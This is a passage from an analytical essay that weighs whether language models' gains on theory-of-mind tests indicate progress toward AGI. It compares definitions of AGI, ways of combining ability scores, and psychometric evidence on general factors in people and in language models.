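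To test the third explanation, researchers would have to look inside a model while it plays. *Agentic Large Language Models* proposes altering a model's representation of a belief during a game such as Hanabi, in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Steele and colleagues have switched the answers to questions about Anna's cup this way, but such an answer is a much simpler output than a move in a game.

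Success in acting can be as ambiguous as failure, because an agent may coordinate well by reacting to where its partner is, without anticipating anything. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) notes that researchers rarely separate reacting from anticipating, so they easily mistake better coordination for better modelling of the partner. In its experiments, agents built on language models showed only shallow modelling of their partners.

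### What the gap means for AGI

AGI depends on what a system can do, and people use what they know about others to decide whom to tell, what to hide and when to wait. A model that can report Agent 1's ignorance but lets that agent guess at the cabinet has gained less of this ability than its answers suggest. The component argument's premise that mental-state tasks measure theory of mind is then true only of the ability to answer questions about minds.

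Riemer and colleagues accept that prediction alone is enough where an AI system only advises and a person decides. But a system limited to advising would fall well short of matching people.

GPT-5's results strengthen the component argument, because they show that a language model can do as well at bringing about beliefs as at answering questions about them. They don't show that the gap closes steadily with time, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, a month after GPT-5, and had a gap of 33 points. The three studies came out between May and July 2026, and stronger models have appeared since, so the scores may understate what models can do now.

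If training a model to act closes the gap between what it infers and what it does, that would count against the emergence argument. Riemer and colleagues found that versions of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions tended to predict the opponent less well but play better, although the differences in play were small compared with the uncertainty. The reasoning model played better still. Models may learn to make these predictions from text but get much of their ability to use them from later training. In that case, the ability that matters for AGI did not simply appear without being trained for.

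None of the 2026 tests involved a model dealing with a person. Rocca and colleagues paired each model with a copy of itself, the characters in Slater and colleagues' test went wherever the model sent them, and other AI agents occupied the house in Juneja and colleagues' test. People misunderstand, refuse and change their minds. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (November 2026) notes that an agent can give a plausible account of someone's intentions without keeping that account consistent or revising it when new evidence arrives. Strong results over long interactions with people would support the component argument much more than another high score on false-belief questions such as the Sally-Anne test.

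## Does AGI require understanding other minds?

Even a model that dealt well with people for months would support the component argument only if AGI includes that ability. It does if AGI means matching people across the full range of cognitive abilities, since understanding others is one of them, but not every definition includes it. It is also easy to confuse whether AGI requires theory of mind with how much of AGI theory of mind makes up. A required ability can still be a small part of the whole, as spark plugs are in a petrol car.

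### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published a taxonomy of ten abilities that its researchers expect general intelligence to need. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composite, meaning they draw on several basic abilities at once.

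Social cognition has three parts: theory of mind, social perception (reading cues such as facial expressions and tone of voice), and social skills, including cooperation, negotiation, persuasion and deception. False-belief stories test only part of theory of mind.

The taxonomy concerns only what a system can do, so a model that gives the same answers as people would get credit for them even if it computed them differently.

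To build a profile of a system, researchers would give the same tasks to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They would then work out, for each faculty, what share of the people the system outperforms. Google DeepMind describes three kinds of result:

- A system below the human median on one or more faculties has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle in at least some real situations.
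- A system above the median on all ten will probably do well in many real situations.
- A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, though the researchers would still want further checks.

The profiles they print are of hypothetical systems, so they don't tell us where any actual model stands on social cognition.

Under this scheme, a system that beat 99% of people on the other nine faculties would still have a "significant weakness" if it fell below the median on social cognition. Half of all people fall below that median. If the ten faculties were independent, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all of them. Abilities tend to be correlated in people, so the real share must be higher, but it would reach half only if the same people were above the median on every faculty. Plenty of people with undoubted general intelligence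 would therefore have a significant weakness. This makes the standard too strict as a test of whether a system is general at all, though it makes sense as a test of whether a system covers everything that people can do.

A low score on theory of mind also wouldn't rule out AGI by itself, because the requirement applies to social cognition as a whole. The researchers say the simplest way to score a faculty is to aggregate the results of its tasks. If those results were averaged, a system that was very persuasive and good at reading faces could score above the median despite a poor theory of mind.

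### Two points out of a hundred

In *A Definition of AGI*, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues divide cognition into ten domains worth ten percentage points each, and they count a system that scores 100% as an AGI. They base the domains on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of statistical work on test scores. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

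None of the ten domains is social. Theory of mind comes under "on-the-spot reasoning", the ability to solve new problems without relying on habit.

| On-the-spot reasoning | Maximum | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Induction | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Theory of mind | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Planning | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Adaptation to unannounced changes of rule | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 0 | 7 |

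A perfect score on theory of mind adds two points, the same as history or calculus. Theory of mind accounts for two of the 30 points that separate GPT-5 from GPT-4. Since GPT-5 already has both points, no later model can exceed GPT-5's total by getting better at mental-state tasks.

Hendrycks and colleagues count some other social abilities elsewhere, placing cognitive empathy under commonsense knowledge and recognising emotions in faces under image captioning. Neither has its own weight, so we can't calculate exactly how much social ability is worth in total. But even if every point for commonsense and for visual perception were social, the sum would be eight points, less than a single domain is worth.

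The two points are also a coarse measure. To earn them, a model must reach human level on two benchmarks, scoring at least 87.5% on FANToM and 85.4% on ToMBench. GPT-4 earned neither point, although it had matched adults on Street and colleagues' test of nested beliefs and beaten them on Strachan and colleagues' test of irony. GPT-5 earned both, despite its trouble with Bawatneh and colleagues' questions about who had access to what information.

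So a system with no theory of mind could score as high as 98%, and it would not be an AGI. On this definition, the component argument's first premise, that AGI requires theory of mind, is true. But the argument supports only a small amount of progress toward AGI, because the part that models have gained is 2% of the whole.

The 2% depends on how the domains are weighted. *A Definition of AGI* weights them equally to prioritise breadth, and acknowledges that this is one of many possible configurations. If Google DeepMind's ten faculties were weighted equally, and the three parts of social cognition were too, theory of mind would be worth about 3.3%, which is still small. Passing these tests would be a large part of the progress needed for AGI only if social ability were considered far more important than the other faculties.

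### Definitions with little room for other people

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition names no abilities, so theory of mind matters only as far as the work requires it. A system could qualify while being hopeless at nursing, teaching and selling, provided those jobs and others like them made up less than half of economically valuable work. But much ordinary office work also involves guessing what a colleague knows or a client wants, so a system might still need theory of mind in practice.

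OpenAI's charter dates from 2018, and AGI has since become less central to how the company publicly describes itself, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly treated AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object to such definitions because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can also earn billions. Profit would be an even worse measure of social understanding than of general intelligence.

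François Chollet's definition of intelligence is further from the component argument. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that skill is only the output of intelligence. Developers can produce almost any amount of skill at a task they know in advance by building in knowledge or supplying enough training data. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system uses its built-in knowledge and experience to acquire new skills. A test of intelligence therefore has to control for that knowledge and experience, and for how different the new tasks are from the old ones.

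Chollet lists theory of mind among the innate assumptions that help people learn quickly, along with basic ideas about objects, numbers and space. On his view, a fair test would assume that both the person and the machine know roughly that some things are agents with goals, and would then measure how fast they learn something new. Passing a false-belief test would earn no credit by itself, especially for a language model that had read millions of stories about people with false beliefs.

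Chollet argues that a machine without the assumptions people are born with, including some about agents, would be at a "critical disadvantage" in learning human tasks, and recommends building them in. So on Chollet's definition of intelligence, some understanding of agents is close to a requirement, but having it doesn't show how intelligent a system is. The understanding involved is also quite basic. Chollet's example is inferring a chase from seeing one object follow another, which means attributing a goal but not a false belief.

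A mental-state task could still measure intelligence in Chollet's sense if it tested learning. Researchers could introduce a model to a partner with unfamiliar habits and count how many encounters the model needs before it responds well. Riemer and colleagues' games of Rock, Paper, Scissors were a crude version of this. But their simple learning program did well without any concept of a mind, so success on such a test would be evidence of efficient learning more than of understanding people.

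Chollet's definition has its own critics. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, though it accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. The approach remains influential. ARC-AGI-3, a current test in this tradition, puts AI agents into unfamiliar games without telling them the goal. ARC Prize (2026), which runs the test, lists on-the-fly learning, exploration and goal-setting among the abilities it rewards, and none of the listed abilities is social.

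### The case for a core component

In *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, Cuzzolin (2026) cites the philosophical view that theory of mind is a core component of AGI and gives reasons why machines need it. People built the world machines have to operate in, so success depends on understanding the other intelligences there. Understanding someone's reasons also helps in rare situations, where past behaviour is a poor guide. A driver who sees a pedestrian pat her pockets and glance back across the road can guess that she has forgotten something and may turn round, even if the driver has never seen anyone do this. Cuzzolin concedes that it is unclear how theory of mind can make up for missing observations if people learn it from observation.

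A review by Langley, Cirstea and colleagues also uses self-driving cars as an example, and calls the ability to infer mental states a prerequisite for integrating AI into society. This is plausible, but it concerns where AI would be useful. A system might be unfit to drive through a busy town and still be general in other respects. Similarly, the abstract of *Towards artificial general intelligence by reverse-engineering the human (heart-)mind* stresses social cognition and a sense of self as requirements for "genuinely human-like" AI, but a general system need not be human-like.

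A better argument is that other abilities depend on theory of mind. People learn much of what they know from each other, and Google DeepMind counts learning by watching others as part of the faculty of learning. Someone who watches a cook burn the onions and throw them away has to recognize that this was a mistake. A learner that couldn't infer intentions would copy it as a step in the recipe. If learning from people generally works like this, a system without theory of mind would lose far more than two points.

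Language models complicate this argument. GPT-4 scored zero for theory of mind and eight out of ten for general knowledge, so a system can evidently learn a lot from human writing without reaching human level on mental-state tasks. However, the zero reflects a strict threshold, and GPT-4 clearly had some of the ability. Learning facts from text also doesn't show that a system could learn a trade by watching someone do it.

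### The case for a general system that is not social

Many people would call a system general if it quickly mastered any new science, language or machine, even if it treated people as unpredictable objects. Chollet argues that people are slow to see intelligence in anything that doesn't resemble them. For example, they don't count an octopus's camouflage as intelligent, however complex and adaptable it is. Refusing to call the system general because it lacks theory of mind might reflect the same prejudice.

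But Chollet defends measuring generality against human abilities. Human intelligence is specialised, much as a very fit person is fit for conditions on Earth and not on Venus, and nobody has a workable way of measuring generality over all possible tasks. One has to choose a range of tasks, and the range that people care about is the only one we can currently assess. Many of the tasks in that range involve other people. The imagined system would be general over the tasks that don't, which might include most of science and engineering, but it would not match people over the whole range.

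Perhaps AGI could get by without understanding other minds. Sarkadi, Alon and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether the benefits of theory of mind can be separated from the rest of human cognition, and they leave the question open. An assistant that can't infer what its user wants can ask, which may work just as well if the user is patient and knows the answer. Asking doesn't help much against a liar or in a negotiation. Hendrycks and colleagues describe similar workarounds for memory, where developers give models very long inputs because the models can't retain what they learn. They warn that such workarounds create a brittle illusion of generality.

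Google DeepMind's researchers also leave open the possibility that a non-social system could be an AGI. They think some aspects of human cognition probably won't matter for artificial systems, and they say empirical work is still needed on how each faculty relates to real-world performance. They expect a system with poor social understanding to do badly in complex interactions with people, but this weakness might not matter for a system that never has such interactions.

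Much of this disagreement is about what to call the imagined system, which would have enormous effects on the world whether or not it counts as AGI. If AGI means matching people, the system doesn't qualify, and the first premise of the component argument holds. If AGI means learning efficiently or doing most paid work, the system might qualify, and the premise fails or becomes a guess about the economy.

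### How much is a gain worth?

Even if a definition of AGI requires theory of mind, the value of a gain in social cognition depends on how one combines the domain scores. Take a system that scores 90 out of 100 in eight domains, 10 in memory and 60 in social cognition. If its social cognition score rises to 90, the arithmetic mean rises from 79 to 82, and the geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the scores) rises from about 69 to 72. If the overall score is the lowest domain score, it stays at 10.

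Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, builds a measure out of this choice. An arithmetic mean lets strength in one domain compensate for weakness in another, so a system with almost no memory can still look nearly general. Fourati puts the different ways of averaging into one formula, where *s* stands for the scores, *n* for how many there are, and *p* for how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses:

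combined score = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

When *p* is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* falls, low scores count for more. The formula approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, gives the harmonic mean at −1, and approaches the minimum as *p* becomes very negative. Fourati averages the result over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. The table applies these methods to the example and shows the effect of improving memory by 30 points instead.

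| Method | Before | Social cognition rises from 60 to 90 | Memory rises from 10 to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 79 | 82 | 82 |
| Geometric mean | 69 | 72 | 80 |
| Harmonic mean | 49 | 50 | 77 |
| Minimum | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Fourati's average | 67 | 70 | 80 |

The two improvements count equally under the arithmetic mean. Under every other method, the gain in memory counts for much more because memory is the weak point. If social cognition had started at 10 and memory at 60, the right-hand column would instead show the value of a gain in social cognition.

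A gain in theory of mind alone would raise the overall score less than the table suggests. If theory of mind rose from 60 to 90 while social perception and social skills stayed at 60, social cognition, taken as the average of the three, would reach only 70, and the overall arithmetic mean would rise by one point.

When Fourati applies the measure to the scores from *A Definition of AGI*, GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 falls from 58% (a point above the published total) to 24%. GPT-5 falls mainly because it scored zero on long-term memory storage. Fourati also simulates an otherwise identical model that scores 30% on storage, and the overall score is substantially higher.

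The exact figures should be treated with some caution. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and the result depends on how tiny it is. Fourati gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, but replacing zeros with 1% would have given about 39%. Fourati argues that the stricter scores agree better with difficult reasoning benchmarks, since GPT-5 got between 10% and 18% on one of them and GPT-4 got about 6% on another. However, this uses only one benchmark per model, a different one each time, and percentages on unrelated scales can easily agree by accident.

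The right method depends on the task. Poor social cognition hardly matters for a proof in number theory, and strength in other areas makes up for it. In a hostage negotiation it would lead to failure, however good the negotiator's memory. No single value of *p* suits both tasks, which is a reason to look at the whole profile of abilities, as Hendrycks and colleagues and Fourati recommend.

The minimum is also a poor guide to how much work remains. Suppose developers later raise the example system's memory score to 90. The minimum then rises from 10 to 90 if social cognition has already improved, but only to 60 if it hasn't. The earlier improvement in social cognition brought the system closer to AGI, but it didn't affect the minimum until memory improved too.

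So the component argument is correct on any definition of AGI that requires theory of mind, because acquiring it leaves less to do. None of these methods measures how much less, because abilities worth the same number of points may take different amounts of effort to achieve. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example, OpenAI's models gained all the points that Hendrycks and colleagues award for theory of mind, but none of the ten for long-term memory storage.

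## Do mental-state ability and general ability rise together?

The indicator argument treats a mental-state score as a sign of general ability, much as a doctor treats a fever as a sign of infection, so it doesn't depend on how much theory of mind matters in itself. It works only if mental-state scores and general ability rise together in language models. Much of the reason to expect this comes from evidence about people, and even in people the link is weaker than one might think.

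### The general factor in people

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 if they do so perfectly, 0 if they show no such tendency, and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on very different mental tests nearly always correlate positively. For example, people with good verbal skills tend to have better memories and do better on spatial tasks. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) puts the average correlation between such tests at about .45 to .50.

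Psychologists summarise this pattern with the general factor, often called *g*. A simple version of it is the first principal component, the weighted total of the test scores that accounts for as much as possible of the variation between people. If there are *k* tests and they all correlate with one another at *r*, its share of the variation is:

share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

The first factor accounts for about 50% of the variance in scores on ten tests that correlate at .45, but only 10% on ten unrelated tests. In studies of people, the general factor usually accounts for 40% to 50%.

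*The Relationship between Theory of Mind and Intelligence* (Navarro, Goring and Conway, 2021) contrasts two interpretations of *g*. In one, *g* is a real ability that causes people to do well on many tests. In the other, it is an index that researchers calculate from the scores, and it no more causes them than a stock-market index causes share prices. The indicator argument works under either interpretation, because an index is good enough for prediction.

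Several studies have measured how closely theory of mind correlates with intelligence in people. In the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, people look at 36 photographs of the area around someone's eyes and choose which of four words describes what the person is feeling. *Sty in the Mind's Eye*, a meta-analysis of the test's properties, calls it the most popular adult measure of individual differences in theory of mind. In pooled results from 3,583 people, scores on the test correlated with intelligence at .24, and *Measuring Individual Differences in Measures of Autism Spectrum Disorders* reports a correlation of .27. *Intelligence and interpersonal sensitivity* (Murphy and Hall, 2010) combined 38 samples with nearly 3,000 people and found a correlation of .19 between intelligence and accuracy in reading others.

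These correlations are small. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one score that the other accounts for, which for .24 is about 6%. A high score on the Eyes test alone would therefore give us very little idea of how intelligent someone is.

### Three tests that barely agree

The Eyes test might just be a poor measure of theory of mind. Navarro (2022), in *What is theory of mind?*, also used two other tests. In one, participants read short stories and have to spot remarks that could upset another character. In the other, the director task, a figure behind a set of shelves asks for an object such as "the small cup". The figure cannot see into some compartments, so a participant who notices an even smaller cup in one of those has to ignore it.

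A group of 203 adults took these three tests online, along with three tests of acquired knowledge and three of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. One of the fluid intelligence tests was Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people choose the missing piece of an abstract pattern.

| | Eyes test | Upsetting remarks | Director task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes test | – | .24 | .17 |
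| Upsetting remarks | .24 | – | .18 |
| Director task | .17 | .18 | – |
| Raven's matrices | .41 | .33 | .32 |
| General knowledge | .33 | .18 | .16 |

Each of the three theory-of-mind tests correlated more strongly with abstract patterns than with either of the other two theory-of-mind tests. By contrast, correlations among the fluid tests ranged from .36 to .56.

Noisy tests make correlations look smaller than they are, and the theory-of-mind tests were the noisiest of the nine. Dividing each correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities corrects for this. With the reliabilities Navarro reports, the correction raises the average correlation among the theory-of-mind tests from .20 to about .28, and their average correlation with Raven's matrices from .35 to about .47. Noise therefore doesn't explain why the theory-of-mind tests correlate so weakly with one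 another.

Navarro also compared several statistical models of the scores. The model with a single factor for all nine tests fitted worst. A model with separate factors for knowledge, fluid intelligence and theory of mind gave impossible values until Navarro let the Eyes test also count toward fluid intelligence. Even then, it fitted no better than a model that treated the theory-of-mind tests as tests of fluid intelligence. Navarro concludes that theory of mind is neither a single ability nor merely a by-product of general intelligence. The data support the first conclusion well, but the second is less certain because the model without a separate theory-of-mind factor fitted at least as well as the model with one.

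Part of the link with Raven's matrices may have nothing to do with reasoning about minds. In a version of the director task without the director, participants must ignore objects on a red background. This takes the same self-restraint but no thought about what anyone can see. Navarro's correlations come only from the version with the director, so they can't separate taking someone's perspective from remembering and following an awkward rule.

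The indicator argument's first premise, that the two abilities go together in people, is therefore true, but the correlation is weak and its strength depends on the test. The Eyes test and the director task are both poor indicators of reasoning, though the Eyes test is somewhat better.

### A separate module?

Some psychologists think people have a mental mechanism dedicated to understanding minds, which develops, and can fail, largely independently of other abilities. *Theory of mind in relation to other cognitive abilities* (Dowker, Frye and Tsuji, 2023) describes a continuing controversy over whether theory of mind is a specific function or whether it depends on, or develops together with, abilities such as language and executive function (planning, self-control and holding information in mind).

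The best-known evidence for a separate mechanism comes from research on autism. In 1985, Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith gave the Sally-Anne task to twenty autistic children, and sixteen failed. Twelve of fourteen children with Down's syndrome passed, although they had lower mental ages than the autistic children. A general intellectual delay could not explain that pattern, so the researchers proposed that autistic children have a specific difficulty with theory of mind.

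Critics point out that four of the autistic children passed, so the difficulty is not universal even in that sample. Bloom and German argue that passing a false-belief task requires abilities other than theory of mind, so a child who fails may still understand minds. Navarro reviews evidence that executive function is one of those abilities. In one experiment, four-year-olds did worse when the character in the story wanted to avoid the object instead of finding it, a change that seems to demand more self-control. In another study, preschoolers who were better at holding back an impulsive response also did much better on theory-of-mind tasks, even after the researchers adjusted for age and language.

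Alan Leslie, who co-wrote the autism study, proposes that the dedicated mechanism is present early, but that a child can't use it properly until executive function has developed enough to suppress the child's own point of view. His theory therefore predicts a correlation with executive function. But the theory is hard to test with correlations, because a general mechanism would produce them too. Brain imaging results are harder to reconcile with a single module, because different theory-of-mind tasks activate clearly different patterns of regions.

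Evidence that the abilities are unrelated is weaker. In *Can only intelligent children do mind reading*, Rajkumar, Yovan and colleagues (2008) tested 105 children aged 8 to 11 and found no significant relationship between mind reading and general intelligence after controlling for other factors, although mind reading was significantly related to social intelligence. But in a sample this size, a true correlation of .20 would reach significance only a little more than half the time. One of the two mind-reading tests was also the same kind of test as the Smarties task, which most children that age find easy. The result is compatible with the small correlations found in adults.

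Whatever the right account of autism is, the results from the children with Down's syndrome matter more here. In the indicator argument, a high mental-state score is evidence of high general ability, but twelve of these children passed the Sally-Anne task with quite low general ability. The task is a poor indicator of general ability above the level at which most people pass it. A language model's pass has the same limitation, even if the comparison with people is otherwise sound.

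### A general factor in language models

Ilić and Gignac treated language models like people taking an intelligence test. In March 2024, they downloaded scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Many of the models were near copies of one another, so the researchers kept only 591. They then assembled twelve tests of commonsense reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge of subjects such as law and medicine.

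All the correlations between tests were positive, with an average of .73, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation. Both figures are well above those for people. One reason is that models don't get tired, so they can take very long tests, which give very reliable scores. One test had more than 10,000 questions. When Ilić and Gignac looked only at the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to .63, which is still higher than in people.

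The tests were also rather alike. Nine of the twelve came from MMLU, a large benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. None of the twelve tested spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. Ilić and Gignac accept that this similarity may have inflated the general factor, but they point out that even the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test correlate with one another at only .55 to .60.

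Scores on the ethics questions and the health questions correlated at .98, while the lowest correlation in the study, .35, was between two sets of elementary mathematics questions. If the correlations reflected how similar the abilities are, one would expect the two mathematics sets to correlate more strongly than ethics and health. A high correlation between a mental-state test and a mathematics test would therefore be weak evidence that they draw on the same ability.

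Ilić and Gignac decline to call their factor artificial general intelligence, partly because the tests were narrow and partly because they doubt whether it reflects intelligence at all. It might reflect achievement, as when a student does well in an exam after studying the material. They cite the psychologist Douglas Detterman's response to Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. IBM had designed Watson to answer *Jeopardy!* questions, so Detterman proposed a harder challenge in which experts would write a new battery of intelligence tests and the computer would have to organise its knowledge by itself. Language models come closer to meeting these conditions than Watson did, since nobody is supposed to train them on the tests. But their training data is so large that it is hard to say which problems are new to them.

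The indicator argument is weaker if mental-state and general-ability scores rise together because of more training data. Models trained on more data may have seen more stories about mistaken people and also more mathematics textbooks. Both scores would then rise, and both gains may be real. But the mental-state score would mainly reflect how much text the model was trained on, and would be little evidence of abilities that can't be learned from text.

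A general factor also does not show how high the abilities are. Gignac and another colleague have proposed that "artificial general intelligence" should refer to the pattern of positive correlations, not to human-level performance. By that definition, a collection of very weak models could have artificial general intelligence.

### What fell in 2024

Newer analyses find an even stronger factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on ten standard benchmarks and found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The percentages are not strictly comparable because the studies used different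 tests and statistical methods.

The "fall" in that paper's title is a fall in the first component's share of the variation among models released at about the same time, not a fall in ability, as scores kept rising.

| Models released | Share on five benchmarks | Share on four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% (7 models) | 92% (8 models) |
| April to September 2024 | 77% (7 models) | 80% (7 models) |
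| September 2024 onwards | not calculated | 64% (4 models) |

The paper's explanation is that the leading companies had all been training bigger models of the same kind on more data. Then they began to specialise, with some concentrating on programming and others training models to reason at length before answering. If that is right, a model's level in one ability now predicts its other abilities less well than it did in 2023, and correlations from the older models would make the indicator argument look stronger than it is.

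But these samples are very small. With seven models and five benchmarks, the first component accounts for a large share of the variance even when the scores are unrelated. In the paper's random shuffles of the scores, it reached 58% or more about one time in twenty. The 64% from four models is close to meaningless, and the paper treats it as only descriptive.

The five benchmarks were also getting too easy, with average performance rising from 59% to 80% between the first two periods. As models approach full marks on a test, differences between their scores are due more to chance, so the test's correlations with other tests fall even if the underlying abilities still rise together. Specialisation may have caused some of the drop in correlations, but the data can't separate the two explanations.

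Another sign of specialisation in the paper is weaker than it looks. After removing the general component from the five scores, the paper finds that the remainders mostly correlate negatively, at −.24 on average, and interprets this as models gaining one ability at the expense of another. However, the five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the component, so each model's remainders must add up to nearly zero. That alone forces their average correlation to about −.25.

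### Few batteries contain a mental-state test

None of this evidence concerns theory of mind. Neither Ilić and Gignac's twelve tests nor the five benchmarks behind the 90% figure include a mental-state test. Haznitrama and colleagues added three tests adapted from neuropsychology, but these cover recognizing abstract patterns, keeping track of which boxes one has opened, and noticing that the rule of a card game has changed.

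The closest evidence comes from an Oxford thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025). It uses the scores of 4,395 models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks on which earlier models had done worse than the average person. One part, Snarks, tests whether a model can detect sarcasm, which usually involves recognising that a speaker doesn't mean their words literally.

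Kearns estimated the models' abilities from 18 of the 19 parts, then predicted scores on the remaining one for the fifth of models that did best on it. For Snarks, the average squared error was 0.53, compared with 3.26 for a prediction from model size alone. The median error across the 19 parts was also 0.53. The errors are not on exactly the same scale, but detecting sarcasm seems to go with the other abilities about as closely as a typical task does.

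This is the best direct evidence for the indicator argument's premise about models, but it is quite limited. Understanding sarcasm is a small part of theory of mind, and models have done it well for years. Kearns also kept nearly every model on the leaderboard, including many variants of the same few originals, so the 4,395 models provide much less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would.

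Results from separate studies can also be compared. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* places models on a scale of general ability from 0 to 100, with Llama 2 at 0, GPT-3.5 at 14 and GPT-4 at 58. Strachan and colleagues tested the same three models, and Llama 2 was the weakest on most of their mental-state tests while GPT-4 did very well. But Llama 2 outperformed GPT-4 on the faux pas test, apparently because of a bias in its answers. On Kosinski's tasks, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. Three models are too few for a meaningful correlation.

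Correlations found in people may not hold in language models. Raven's matrices, a standard measure of general intelligence, were the test most closely related to theory of mind in people. But when Haznitrama and colleagues gave language models a version with pictures, scores correlated at only .09 with the average of eleven standard benchmarks. The comparison included only six models, so the true correlation could be much higher. Still, the three neuropsychological tests together correlated with the same average at .86, which suggests that researchers have to check test by test whether an ability follows the general trend in models.

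### Why everything rises at once

Even a high correlation between mental-state and general ability would need careful interpretation. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Among language models, size and release date are confounders, as age is among children. Newer models usually have more training data and better training methods, which raise almost every score together.

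In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, release date alone accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variation in scores on each of the five benchmarks. Removing this trend reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. Among the models Ilić and Gignac studied, the general factor correlated at .54 with the number of parameters, and it rose most steeply among models with up to about ten billion parameters.

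A partial correlation estimates what is left between two scores after removing what a third quantity predicts about each. Suppose that across many models, mental-state scores correlate with mathematics scores at .80. Suppose also that mental-state scores correlate with the scale of the model at .90, and mathematics scores with scale at .85. The partial correlation is then:

(.80 − .90 × .85) / √((1 − .90²) × (1 − .85²)) = .035 / .230 ≈ .15

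If scale were the only connection between the two scores, they would correlate at .90 × .85, or about .77. The observed correlation, .80, is barely higher. Among models of the same scale, a mental-state score would account for only about 2% of the variation in mathematics scores.

The partial correlation is very sensitive to the starting correlation. It would be .37 if the starting correlation were .85 instead of .80, and slightly negative if it were .75. Reliably detecting a partial correlation of .15 would take roughly 350 independent models, but Tong and colleagues' large mental-state benchmark covered 22.

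Controlling for scale also leaves too much of the link in place if scale is measured poorly. The number of parameters is a crude measure, because a small model with good training data can beat a larger one with worse data. If both scores correlated with the parameter count at only .70, the same calculation would leave a partial correlation of .61, and much of that might come from differences in training that the parameter count doesn't capture.

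Kearns found an average correlation of .64 across the 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard. It fell to .48 after Kearns controlled for parameter count. So size, measured this way, explains some of the general pattern in these data but not most of it.

Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies is largely a stand-in for scale. A conventional analysis of the thesis's data finds one factor that accounts for 72% of the variation the tests share. Kearns's preferred statistical model, which controls for the language models' size, splits this into two large factors of 41% and 36% and a smaller one. But it also transforms the scores to allow for performance levelling off at the top and bottom. A version that transforms the scores but leaves out size found nearly the same split, so the transformation, more than the control for size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor.

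A partial correlation near zero would not refute the indicator argument outright. Someone who knew only a model's mental-state score could still make a sensible guess about its mathematics, just as one could make a sensible guess about a child's vocabulary from shoe size alone. But the score would add almost nothing for someone who already knew the model's size and release date.

Bigger models may do better on mental-state tasks *because* they have greater general ability. If so, controlling for scale also removes part of the general ability that the score is supposed to indicate, and a low partial correlation would understate the connection. We can't tell from a correlation whether scale raises the two scores separately or raises a common ability that both depend on.

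### Does improving one ability improve the other?

Training a model on mental-state tasks alone would help to show whether a common ability lies behind the scores. If one does, the model should also improve on unfamiliar social tasks, and perhaps on some tasks that have nothing to do with people. If the general factor is only a summary of the scores, the gains could be limited to the kinds of task the model was trained on, as when a student practises one kind of exam question.

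The factor analyses can't test this, because they only compare finished models. Some experiments come closer, but they work in the opposite direction, changing something general and measuring mental-state scores. Google's instruction training raised PaLM's score on Street and colleagues' statements about mental states, but raised its score on plain facts even more. The model had probably just learned how to answer questions of that form, which is a minor ability for the two tasks to share.

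Training in reasoning has had more mixed results. It made models more reliable on altered false-belief stories, but reasoning models did worse than ordinary ones on some benchmarks of social reasoning and higher-order belief. On one benchmark, OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model designed for mathematics, science and programming, beat the older GPT-4o on questions about false beliefs but did far worse on questions about true ones.

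Researchers can also look for a common cause by damaging a model. Wu and colleagues' alterations harmed academic knowledge as well as performance on Kosinski's tasks in most models, but they did this by disrupting how the models keep track of word order. Almost any use of language depends on tracking word order, so the shared damage is weak evidence about whether better social reasoning would improve mathematics.

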